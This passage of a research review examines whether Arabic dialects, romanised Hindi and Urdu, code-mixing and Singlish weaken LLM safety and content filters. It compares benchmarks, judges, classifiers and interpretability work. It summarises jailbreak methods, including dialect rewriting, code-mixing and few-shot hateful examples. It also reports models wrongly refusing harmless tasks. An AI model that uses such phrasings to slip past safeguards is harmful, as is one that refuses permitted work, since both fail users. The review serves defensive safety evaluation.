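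Zaghouani and colleagues sent 500 of the prompts to seven models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. Qwen3.6-plus gave one unsafe answer (0.2%), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three, Fanar 2 gave five, and GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the seven, gave 23 (4.6%). The researchers conclude that leading models are generally robust to harmful requests in dialect.

These rates combine all six varieties, including Modern Standard Arabic. If the sample kept the proportions of the full dataset, it had about 240 prompts in the standard, 50 in Moroccan and 20 in Algerian. With so few prompts and unsafe answers, a split by dialect could not have shown much. If a model failed at the rates Qwen 3.8 showed on all of SalamahBench, one would expect three or four unsafe answers from 250 standard prompts and six to nine from 250 dialect prompts, a difference that could easily be chance.

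The judge, GPT-5.2, is a bigger problem. One person relabelled 242 answers and agreed with it on 77.7% of them, which is only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.44). GPT-5.2 mostly erred by passing answers the person considered unsafe, so Zaghouani and colleagues call their rates conservative.

The true rates could be much higher. GPT-5.2 marked only 60 of the 3,500 answers unsafe. Even if all 60 were among the 242 that the person checked, the agreement rate and the kappa together imply that the person found about 33 unsafe answers among the 182 that GPT-5.2 had passed, or nearly one in five. If those 182 answers were typical, the models' average unsafe rate would be well above 5%. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 242, and the person may have applied a strict standard, so these figures can't support a new estimate. Still, "below 5%" is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.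 Judges can also mark safe answers unsafe, as GPT-4o did in the *Jais 2* rerun.

### A filter that does worse in Moroccan

Zaghouani and colleagues also used the prompts to train classifiers that recognise harmful requests. Their best one builds on MARBERTv2, a language model trained on about a billion Arabic tweets. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines two measures for each category: the share of the category's prompts that the classifier found, and the share of its labels for that category that were right. The results are then averaged across categories, and a perfect score is 1.

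When the classifier sorted prompts into seven categories of harm, it scored 0.92 on Egyptian and 0.69 on Moroccan. The dataset has slightly more Moroccan prompts (2,393) than Egyptian ones (2,264), so a shortage of training examples can't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the text Arabic models first learn from contains too little North African dialect.

That may be part of the reason, but the two scores are not directly comparable. More than half of the Egyptian prompts concern adult content, the category that the classifier identified most accurately, at 98.6%. The Moroccan set has no adult content. If the classifier put even one Moroccan prompt in that category, common scoring software would score the category as zero and include it in the average. An average of 0.80 over the six categories that do occur would then become 0.69. The classifier scored exactly 0.80 on Algerian,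 and it sorted 81% of prompts correctly in both Algerian and Moroccan. So Moroccan may be no harder than Algerian, and the gap with Egyptian is probably smaller than the scores of 0.92 and 0.69 suggest.

The classifier still did worse on Moroccan in the easier task of separating safe prompts from harmful ones, scoring 0.85 compared with at least 0.95 on every other variety. Moroccan prompts made up a tenth of the test set but around four in ten of the mistakes. Syrian is the fairest comparison because it has a similar share of safe prompts. The classifier scored 0.96 on Syrian, though the dataset has more than twice as many Syrian prompts as Moroccan ones. These results are for a filter that reads requests, and a chatbot could still refuse a Moroccan request that such a filter had let through.

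### Dialects of other languages

*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) reports a small paired test in Chinese. Xu used a model to translate 50 harmful prompts from English into Mandarin, Shanghainese and Cantonese, and sent them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in May 2026. The Shanghainese and Cantonese versions drew unsafe answers 0% to 4% of the time, about as often as the English and Mandarin ones. With 50 prompts, 4% is two unsafe answers, so the test could have missed a shift as large as Karnak's. It also relied on machine translation and used GPT-4o, one of the models tested, as the judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) rates the safety of two models in Cantonese as "reasonably good" on privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, but it is less useful here because it makes no paired comparison with Mandarin.

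The results for Nigerian Pidgin, a spoken language that takes much of its vocabulary from English, are closer to those for Arabic. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares Pidgin with English and Yoruba on six models. The models refused 52% of direct requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, and 27% of the attacks succeeded in each language. But for political manipulation, the models refused 40% of the English prompts, 32% of the Pidgin ones and 12% of the Yoruba ones. As with ALLaM, a test with only one category could have found a difference or missed it, depending on the category.

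In Bengali, everyday language drew fewer harmful answers than formal language. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same harmful acts, written in several forms. The models gave partly or fully harmful answers to 63.3% of requests that read like a formal newspaper investigation, compared with 45.8% of casual messages in Banglish, the mixture of Bengali and English that young Bangladeshis use in chats. The rate for direct requests in English was about 50%.

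The 17-point gap that Islam and colleagues present as an effect of register may partly reflect the reasons given for asking. The formal version comes from an investigative journalist, who has a respectable reason to want the details of a crime because exposing it means describing it. The casual version comes from a friend asking for help or a person in an emergency. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the excuse would require testing a casual message from a journalist and a formal letter from a person in trouble. Still, the result shows that a tester who tried only slang would have missed the worst failures.

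*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Models refused prompts phrased in a dialect less often than prompts in which the user stated an identity, and for the Singaporean group refusals fell almost to zero. Fewer refusals don't establish the collapse of safety guardrails that the paper describes, because a refusal is only useful if the request deserved one. The models could equally have stopped reacting to the stated identity. The paper also compares dialect with a stated identity, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect as SalamahBench does.

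### Is dialect now a minor risk for strong models?

For direct requests, averaged over many topics, dialect is probably a small risk compared with the choice of model. The low rates of unsafe answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-plus and Qwen 3.8 suggest that strong models seem to recognise most plainly harmful requests in both Egyptian and standard Arabic. None of these tests showed the large, general rise in unsafe answers we would expect if dialect were a general way round safety training, as some of the 2024 results on unusual writing seemed to imply.

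It is harder to judge whether dialect weakens safety beyond direct requests, because the tests are easy. Zaghouani and colleagues allowed their writers to express harmful intent but did not ask them to disguise it as a determined attacker would. One prompt classed as harmful comes from someone who has been insulted and wonders whether to hit back or answer with insults. Almost any modern chatbot would advise calm. Most of the harmful prompts are also recognisable from their wording. A simple classifier that only counts words and letter sequences scored 0.93 at separating them from the safe ones. SalamahBench is harder because some of its sources contain indirect or adversarial prompts, but it does not report separately how dialect affects those prompts.

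Fanar 2's results on both tests show how much the rates depend on the test. On SalamahBench, 9.2% of its answers were unsafe or controversial, and 4.2% were clearly unsafe. On the 500 human-written prompts, the figure was 1%. The tests used different prompts and judges, so the lower figure doesn't show that Fanar 2 is safer with natural dialect than with translated dialect.

Harder tests have so far been no more informative about dialect. Xu's plain requests almost never worked, while the persuasive phrasings he found by automated search succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every variety, including ordinary Mandarin, so dialect could make little difference in either case. An effect would be easiest to see with prompts on which models fail some of the time. The standard Arabic prompts of Abed and colleagues meet this condition, since even the best model scored only 68% for safety. Nobody seems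 to have rewritten them in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic and run them again.

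## Why can the same meaning in another form change what a model does?

Two explanations have reasonable support. A model may understand a request in an unusual form but fail to connect it with refusal, or it may not understand the request at all. There is weaker evidence that the model splits unfamiliar spellings into unhelpful pieces, and that it gives less weight to the words that signal harm. The studies that examine models' internal calculations use open models, which give researchers the access they need.

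### How a model splits words

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. Developers build the list from character sequences that are common in a large sample of text. A common English word is usually one token. The tokeniser splits rare words into several tokens, and does the same to words in scripts that were scarce in the sample.

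The Hindi word for "sun", सूरज, is a harmless example. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, spell it *suraj* in Latin letters. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, spell it *sooraj*, although Alan Saji worked on both papers. A tokeniser might split the three forms like this:

| Form | Possible pieces | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| सूरज | स + ू + र + ज | 4 |
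| *suraj* | sur + aj | 2 |
| *sooraj* | so + or + aj | 3 |

The first row follows Llama 2, an older Meta model that gives each Devanagari character its own token, as Gurgurov and colleagues note. Llama 3 breaks the characters into smaller units. Computers store each of these four characters as three bytes, so the word can take up to 12 tokens. The two Latin splits are invented for illustration, and a real tokeniser may split the word elsewhere.

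The Latin pieces *so* and *or* are common English words, but the sequence *so + or + aj* is unusual, so a model has had less training in linking it to the sun. The same can happen to a word that signals harm. An Egyptian word with eight spellings, like the one Keleg and colleagues collected, may have eight different token sequences, and safety training may have covered none of them.

Gupta and colleagues warn that variable spelling complicates tokenisation, and Aswal and Jaiswal, who studied Hinglish, also identify irregular spelling as a weakness. Yet Gupta and colleagues advise developers to convert text into Latin letters when a model performs poorly in another script. Tokenisers often break non-Latin words into meaningless fragments, and Latin spelling lets a model reuse pieces it learned from English. Tokenisation can therefore make romanised text easier or harder for a model to process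 than the native script, so tokenisation alone doesn't predict which form will get more unsafe answers.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested the link in IndicJR by correlating features of the text with the change in jailbreak success rate when prompts moved from native script to Latin letters, or to alternating lines of the two. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

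| Feature of the text | Native to Latin | Native to alternating lines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Latin letters | +0.31 | +0.32 |
| Bytes per character | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| Tokens per character | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Average word length | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Judging by the squared correlations, the share of Latin letters accounts for about 10% of the variation and tokens per character for about 1%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect of script partly to tokenisation, but tokens per character, the most direct measure of splitting, has one of the weaker relationships. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character three, so bytes per character mostly measures the share of Latin letters again and adds little.

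Even the 10% is hard to interpret. The success rate fell on average when text was rewritten in Latin letters, but the positive correlation, read literally, means it fell less where the share of Latin letters was higher. The p-values imply only about 550 data points, so each is probably an average for one model, language and type of attack. Elsewhere, the paper uses "token" to mean a word between spaces. If it does so here too, the correlation is unrelated to how models split words.

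### Does the meaning survive a change of script?

Studies of open models have found a good deal of overlap in how a model internally represents the same sentence in two scripts, at least for standard spelling. We would expect much less overlap if the way text is split into tokens were the main problem.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) tests Google's Gemma models on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Tokenisers split the two versions completely differently. The study breaks each model's internal state into separate features and measures how many active features two sentences share. The overlap is about 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts, where 1 would mean identical features. It is 0.47 for paraphrases across the two scripts and 0.28 for the random baseline. Larger models are more consistent across scripts.

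Saji and colleagues compared how Gemma 2 (9B) processes Indian languages in native and Latin script. They had the model translate one word, but replaced its internal state at that word with the state from a prompt about another, such as "elephant". When the swap came early enough, the model translated "elephant" instead. The probability of this was almost the same whether the replacement state came from a word in native script or in Latin letters. The researchers conclude that the model understands romanised text about as well as native script, but they tested only single common words with standardised spellings.

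Gemma 2 (9B) also showed the largest effect of romanisation in IndicJR, where its success rate fell by 0.64. Both teams romanised their Indian-language text with software from AI4Bharat, an Indian research centre. So trouble recognising common romanised words probably didn't cause the failure. The model may instead have failed to follow a whole passage or keep to the required reply format.

Latin letters may play a part even when a model writes in another script. Saji and colleagues looked at the word pieces a model would have produced if its calculation had stopped a few layers early. In six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese, romanised pieces of the answer sometimes appeared before the native script did.

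Gurgurov and colleagues then found that they could change the script of an answer while largely keeping its content. In Llama 3.1 (8B), replacing the output of five small components throughout an answer switched it from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. They also report that the native-script and Latin versions of a sentence become easier to tell apart in later layers. This is a little surprising because the two versions share almost no tokens, so one would expect a simple classifier to separate them from the start. In two of the four models it mostly could, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

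These experiments are some evidence that a change of script alone does not destroy the meaning of ordinary words, though irregular spelling still could. Because none of them used harmful requests, they don't show whether a model that keeps the meaning will refuse when it should.

### Understanding a request without refusing it

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. If nearly all of those requests are in English or another standard language, the model may refuse less reliably when the same request is written in dialect. Developers rarely publish what their safety data contains, so we mostly infer this gap in the data from how models behave.

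Some researchers look for the gap inside the model. At any point in its calculation, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) averages this state over harmful requests in one language and over harmless ones, and takes the difference:

harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

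The researchers scale the result to length 1 and score each new request by how far the model's internal state lies along that direction. They test 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. If the harmful requests score clearly higher, the internal state contains the information that they are harmful. If the model answers them anyway, the failure is in the step from that information to refusal. The paper's title states the conclusion that safety failures in languages with little training data are failures of action.

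*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) places the problem earlier in the model's processing. Models seem to use one internal direction for refusal in every language, but in many languages their representations of harmful and harmless requests are too close together for harmful ones to trigger refusal reliably. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2025 study measured the separation at the layer where refusal begins. The signal for harm could be present in one part of a model and lost before it reaches another. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites work that found different directions for harm and for refusal, along with jailbreaks that separate the two.

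This research compares whole languages, so applying its findings to Arabizi or Moroccan Arabic is an extrapolation. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), for example, includes Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It ranks languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and a figure for Arabic as a whole would not show how much of the text was Moroccan.

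Al Ghanim and colleagues provide the closest evidence for romanised text. When they wrote requests in accented transliteration, GPT-4 refused most of them only if it was told to translate them first. It could therefore evidently read the requests, but it did not reliably connect them with refusal.

### Which words the model gives weight to

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mixing languages makes a model give less weight to the words that would normally signal harm.

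Researchers took questions designed to draw out offensive or harmful answers and mixed English with each of ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the words, which is closer to how bilingual people write than the ten-language sentences in CSRT. Averaged over the ten languages, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful rose from 9% to 68% for Phi (4B), from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 (8B), and from 18% to 72% for Mistral (7B).

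The exact size of these increases is uncertain because the English and mixed rates may be based on different questions or scoring methods. If there were 74 questions per language, each rate should correspond to a whole number of answers out of 74. All the English rates do, but most of the mixed rates do not.

To see which words mattered, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word in the question contributed to the answer. They ranked the words and compared the ranks:

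importance = 1 / rank

drift = importance in English − importance in the mixed version

A word that falls from first place to fourth has a drift of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. One that falls from tenth to fortieth has a drift of only 0.075, so the measure mainly picks up changes near the top. When the English answer was harmless and the mixed answer harmful, words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost a lot of importance. The ranks changed little when both answers were harmful or both were harmless.

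That pattern fits the proposed cause, but it would also appear if the cause ran the other way. The method measures each word's influence on the answer the model gave. A refusal and a helpful reply are different texts, so different words will influence each. The drift may therefore result from the model answering instead of refusing. The main worked example is also doubtful, because its two questions may not have the same meaning. The key words in the English question include "waste", while the mixed-language question is about defacing historical sites.

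Banerjee and colleagues then ran a more direct test. If the model fails because it misses toxic words in another language, translating only those words should have much the same effect as mixing languages throughout the question. The table shows the percentage of Mistral's answers that were harmful.

| Question | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 19 |
| Most toxic word translated | 28 | 51 |
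| Two most toxic words translated | 18 | 39 |
| Fully mixed | 64 | 76 |

Translating the toxic words made almost no difference in Bengali. The effect was clearer in Spanish, but still much smaller than that of full mixing. Translating the less toxic words had more effect: on average across the languages, 64% to 65% of answers were harmful, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. This counts against the simplest version of their account, in which the model misses the warning words.

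The experiment has two other weaknesses. Translation sometimes softened the question, as when "psychopaths" became *pagol*, a Bengali word for "mad". And translating one mild word worked about as well as translating five, which suggests that something else contributed. In these tests, the researchers also asked the model to answer in mixed language. They report no test of this instruction with the unaltered English question, so the instruction may explain part of the rise.

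### Failing to understand

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can hardly give useful help with it, so most studies would count its answer as safe. Misunderstanding is the best documented of the four causes, because Al Ghanim and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4 had translated or misunderstood 79% of the requests in Arabizi with numerals. The rate surely differs for newer models.

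A model can also refuse for reasons other than recognising harm. In IndicJR's structured format, GPT-4o refused 65% of plain, harmless tasks and Llama 3.3 (70B) refused 92%, but neither refused any in free text. Some of the mistaken refusals Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined were replies that no text had been supplied, although it was in the prompt. Researchers who counted only refusals would mistake these for caution.

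*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds some sign of this difference inside models. It identifies one internal direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals due to danger. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, though the size of the effect varied by model family. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the first direction produced more explanations about not knowing, while adding the second produced more explanations about safety.

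### Combining understanding and recognition

The confusing results are easier to follow if we ask whether the model understood each harmful request and whether it recognised the harm.

| | Recognises the harm | Does not recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the request** | Refuses for the right reason | Gives harmful help |
| **Does not understand the request** | Refuses because of a familiar alarming word | Translates, answers off topic or produces nonsense |

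Here, "recognises" means that the model registers the harm and acts on it. The work on internal directions separates those two steps, but someone who reads only the answers can't tell them apart. Some answers may also fit none of these categories exactly, for example when a model understands half a request.

Only the top right box contains useful harmful help, so as a rough approximation:

unsafe rate = share of requests understood × share of those in which the model misses the harm

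The results of Al Ghanim and colleagues show how this works. If we assume that GPT-4 understood every request it refused or answered unsafely, it understood 97.7% of the requests in standard Arabic and missed the harm in 2.6% of those, so it answered 2.5% of all the requests unsafely. In Arabizi with numerals, it understood only 20.6% but missed the harm in 16.8% of those, so it answered 3.5% of all the requests unsafely. The unsafe rate rose slightly because the share of understood requests in which it missed the harm grew by a factor of 6.6, while the share it understood fell by a factor of 4.7.

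A small change in how many Arabizi requests GPT-4 understood could have reversed the result. If it had understood 10% of them and missed the harm in those just as often, its unsafe rate would have been 1.7%, and Arabizi would have looked safer than standard Arabic. If it had understood 60%, the rate would have been about 10%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because a model that understands Arabizi better may also recognise harm better.

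Most of IndicJR is not in the table because its wrapped tasks contain no harm to recognise. Its lower "jailbreak" rate for romanised text is not evidence of whether a model would refuse a dangerous romanised request that it understood.

The same reasoning may explain why dialect made ALLaM safer on weapons but less safe on intellectual property. The model may have misinterpreted technical questions about weapons, but followed simple requests for protected material without recognising the problem. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have checked whether its answers show that it understood the requests.

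Better language skills could also make a model less safe for a time. Some harmful requests in Arabizi currently fail because the model misunderstands them. Training on more Arabizi would reduce these misunderstandings. Unless the model also learned to recognise harm in Arabizi, it could then give unsafe answers more often, even though its safety training was no worse.

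## What do safety filters miss or wrongly flag in everyday language?

Safety filters miss some harmful messages in everyday language and wrongly flag some harmless ones, and different filters lean towards different errors. Both errors can occur when nobody is trying to trick the filter. A filter may miss a hint at suicide in Urdu written in Latin letters, so the writer gets no offer of help. It may also block a harmless message written in ordinary African American English. The most detailed evidence on reducing these errors comes from Singapore, where a government team has built two filters using Singlish text.

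### Harm that models miss in Urdu

Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested seven models on messages in English, in mixed Urdu and English, and in Urdu written in Latin letters. Detection fell in the other two forms compared with English, and was worst for passive suicidal thoughts, in which a person wishes to be dead but mentions no plan. Such messages are hard to detect in any language because the writer may use no word that a filter links with suicide.

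*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) found a different pattern for abusive posts. Five models labelled about 4,400 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled their own translations. Three of the datasets were in Urdu script, one was in Latin letters, and one mixed English with Latin-letter Urdu. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o changed their labels for 16% to 18% of posts, while Llama 3.1 (8B) changed 27% and Qwen 2.5 (7B) changed 32%.

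The researchers count a post as "missed in Urdu" if the model labelled the Urdu original normal but its translation hateful or offensive. The miss rate ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen. For every model, these misses made up less than a third of the labels that changed between the two versions. In the other cases, the model flagged only the Urdu version or switched the label between "hateful" and "offensive".

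For every model, the labels changed least on the Latin-letter and mixed posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues think this may be because such text shares more words and tokens with English. They call the result only suggestive because they had one dataset for each form and the mixed posts came from a collection about emotions. Stable labels can also be wrong, since a model that labels a hateful post normal in both languages counts as perfectly consistent.

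That kind of miss may be much more common. The original annotators had labelled 1,216 posts hateful that all five models labelled normal. Those posts make up more than a fifth of the posts in the study. Some of the annotators' labels are probably wrong. In a pilot, the researchers found a post labelled hateful that defended a religious minority. They have not yet reviewed the 1,216 posts. Their results don't contradict those of Jamil and Rafi, because a model can label insults consistently and still fail to detect that a person is in distress.

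### How GovTech built a filter for Singlish

A filter designed only for standard English can miss insults in Singlish. "CECA", for example, is the acronym of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, but some Singaporeans use it as a slur for Indians. A filter that always flags the word would also block news about the agreement.

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes the first filter that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built for such text. Foo and Khoo started with 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on a popular local forum and in three Singaporean Reddit communities. Few of the comments were unsafe, partly because moderators had often removed the worst ones, so Foo and Khoo took 69,000 comments from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 from the rest.

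Three language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2, labelled each comment for seven kinds of harm, using instructions that explained common offensive Singlish slang. Foo and Khoo dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. To train the classifier that separates safe from unsafe text, they kept only the 99,597 comments on which all three models agreed, 72% of the total.

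The classifier has two parts. An embedding model turns a comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ridge regression, a simple statistical method, turns those numbers into a score for the comment. More complex methods did no better than ridge regression, but the choice of embedding model made a large difference. The classifier's performance score was 0.819 out of 1 with a large general-purpose embedding model, but only 0.194 with SingBERT, a model already adapted to Singlish and Malaysian English.

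That score combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe comments that the filter flags, across every sensitivity setting. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.675, Jigsaw's Perspective 0.588 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.459. LionGuard therefore led its best competitor by 14 percentage points, which the paper writes as 14%. For separate kinds of harm, the paper reports a lead of "up to 51%". That figure comes from the violence category, where LionGuard scored 0.514 and Llama Guard 0.005. LionGuard led OpenAI by 38 points in the same category.

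The comparison favours LionGuard in two ways. The test labels came from the same three models that labelled the training data, so LionGuard had learned the definitions used to grade it. Also, 87% of the unsafe comments were labelled "toxic", a category that covers rudeness and profanity and that OpenAI's service and Llama Guard don't have. Perspective does have it, though, and scored 0.342 on toxic comments against LionGuard's 0.827, so different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

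On self-harm, LionGuard scored 0.507, barely better than OpenAI's service at 0.488. Only 82 of the 138,000 comments had that label, so a test set containing 15% of the data would have about 12 of them, too few to judge a filter for suicidal messages.

People also disagreed about what was unsafe. Foo and Khoo had 95 workers who understood Singlish label 11,997 comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 52.9% of cases. On the 3,332 comments where the three workers agreed with each other and so did the three models, the workers' answer matched the models' 94.1% of the time. That is reassuring about clear cases, but it leaves out nearly three quarters of the sample.

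### What changed in LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues rebuilt the filter as LionGuard 2, using an embedding model from OpenAI and adding Chinese, Malay and partial support for Tamil. The new version also distinguishes two levels of severity for four of its six kinds of harm. For self-harm, the levels are thinking about it and acting on it. They trained it on only 26,207 texts, 78% of them local forum comments. The rest were comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and public English texts.

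The filter runs on AI Guardian, a platform where public-sector developers can add safety checks to their applications. The paper compares the filter with seven other systems, including its predecessor, on 17 test sets, although Thian writes in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that it matched or beat 16.

The table shows F1 scores on three of these sets, all in Singlish. F1 combines precision and recall at a fixed sensitivity setting, and a perfect score is 100.

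| Filter | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 55.2 | 85.9 | 94.7 |

LionGuard 2 has a large lead on RabakBench and a smaller one on the other two sets. Surprisingly, the older version did worse than OpenAI's service on all three, although the original LionGuard had beaten that service on its own test data. The fixed setting may not have suited the older version. Even so, a filter trained on 2020–2023 forum comments evidently did not handle all Singlish well.

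The results for LionGuard 2 also need an outside check, because the four people who wrote its paper also wrote the RabakBench paper, and one of them, Roy Ka-Wei Lee, worked on the other two test sets.

Loose spelling affects LionGuard 2 less than OpenAI's service, which matters for people who type quickly on a phone. When Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to RabakBench, LionGuard 2's score fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. In Tamil, however, LionGuard 2 scored only 66.6 on RabakBench, behind Google's filter at 73.4 and the older LionGuard at 69.1.

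### How chatbots respond to hateful Singlish

A filter matters less if the chatbot behind it responds safely anyway. SGToxicGuard, which Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, introduced, tests this with hateful statements about groups in Singapore. It covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and has three scenarios:

- In the conversation task, one speaker makes a hateful remark and the model writes the other speaker's reply.
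- In the question-answering task, the model fills a blank in a hateful statement. It can name one of fifteen vulnerable groups or say that it isn't sure.
- In the tweet task, the model turns a hateful statement into an engaging post that looks acceptable.

The conversation task is the closest to ordinary use, since people may quote or repeat something hateful without trying to trick the model. Hu and colleagues ran it with the remark alone, and again after showing the model two examples of hateful replies, which is closer to an attack. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled hateful.

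| Model | English, remark alone | Singlish, remark alone | English, after examples | Singlish, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 26.4 |
| SeaLLM | 2.9 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Without the examples, most models rarely replied with hate in Singlish. GPT-4o mini gave about two hateful replies out of 2,314 (0.09%), though it was judging its own replies. SeaLLM gave about 200.

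SeaLLM and SEA-LION, both tuned for South-East Asian languages, had the highest Singlish rates after the examples. Regional training can teach a model to continue a conversation in the local style without teaching it when to stop, which would fit these figures. But Hu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the other models in the table differ in much more than their regional training.

Filters catch many of these statements but not all. Every statement is hateful, so a filter loses points only by missing some. OpenAI's score of 77.3 means it missed at least 23% of the Singlish ones. LionGuard 2's score of 99.7 doesn't measure how often it flags harmless Singlish, because the test contains no harmless statements.

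### When filters flag harmless dialect

The best-known research on false alarms concerns African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets repeated the pattern. They were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" when the tweets were in the dialect or by people who identified as African American. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which describes this work, also cites Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), who found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

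The people who label the data are part of the cause. Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes research from 2022 in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter that learns from such raters will wrongly flag the dialect and miss anti-Black language.

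False alarms can also affect later models, because developers use toxicity filters to clean training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, and that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. A model trained on the filtered text has little chance to learn what harmless writing in the dialect looks like.

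The 2019 findings are out of date for current products, and there are few newer tests. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English. A higher score blocks a message only if it crosses the threshold the operator has chosen, so this doesn't mean 1.8 times as many false alarms. Ghimire argues that the choice of threshold causes much of the harm.

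In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators, using 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five varieties of English, including African American, Singaporean and Jamaican English. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged by NSFW-T, an open filter from 2022, and LatentGuard, a research filter from 2024.

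| Filter and variety | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, standard English | 71.6 | 15.6 |
| NSFW-T, African American English | 88.1 | 32.4 |
| NSFW-T, Chicano English | 76.1 | 43.8 |
| LatentGuard, standard English | 37.3 | 3.8 |
| LatentGuard, African American English | 52.4 | 8.1 |
| LatentGuard, Chicano English | 45.2 | 2.8 |

The safety filter NSFW-T scored a harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above its threshold of 0.5. It flagged about 400 more of the 2,400 harmless prompts in African American English than in standard English. But false alarms were about as common in Indian English as in standard English, and less common in Jamaican English.

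LatentGuard flagged more harmful prompts when they were written in African American or Chicano English. Kim and colleagues call this "over-flagging", but it is an improvement, because a filter should flag harmful prompts. The problem was false alarms, which rose from 3.8% to 8.1% in African American English.

OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in the standard language. It flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, where it missed about 100 more prompts than in standard English. It also missed more harm in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. In standard English it flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts, so its main problem there is missed harm rather than false alarms.

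The researchers tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the prompts differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not have the same effect as the dialect, so a general weakness with odd spelling is an unlikely explanation.

The dialect versions may be unnatural. Their meaning hardly changed when another model translated them back into standard English, but that doesn't show that a speaker would write "da window" in a request for a photograph. The results are good evidence that some filters still react to features of dialect, but weaker evidence of how often real users run into this problem.

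### Why catching more harm can mean more false alarms

Most filters give each message a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. NSFW-T behaved almost as though its threshold were lower for messages in African American English.

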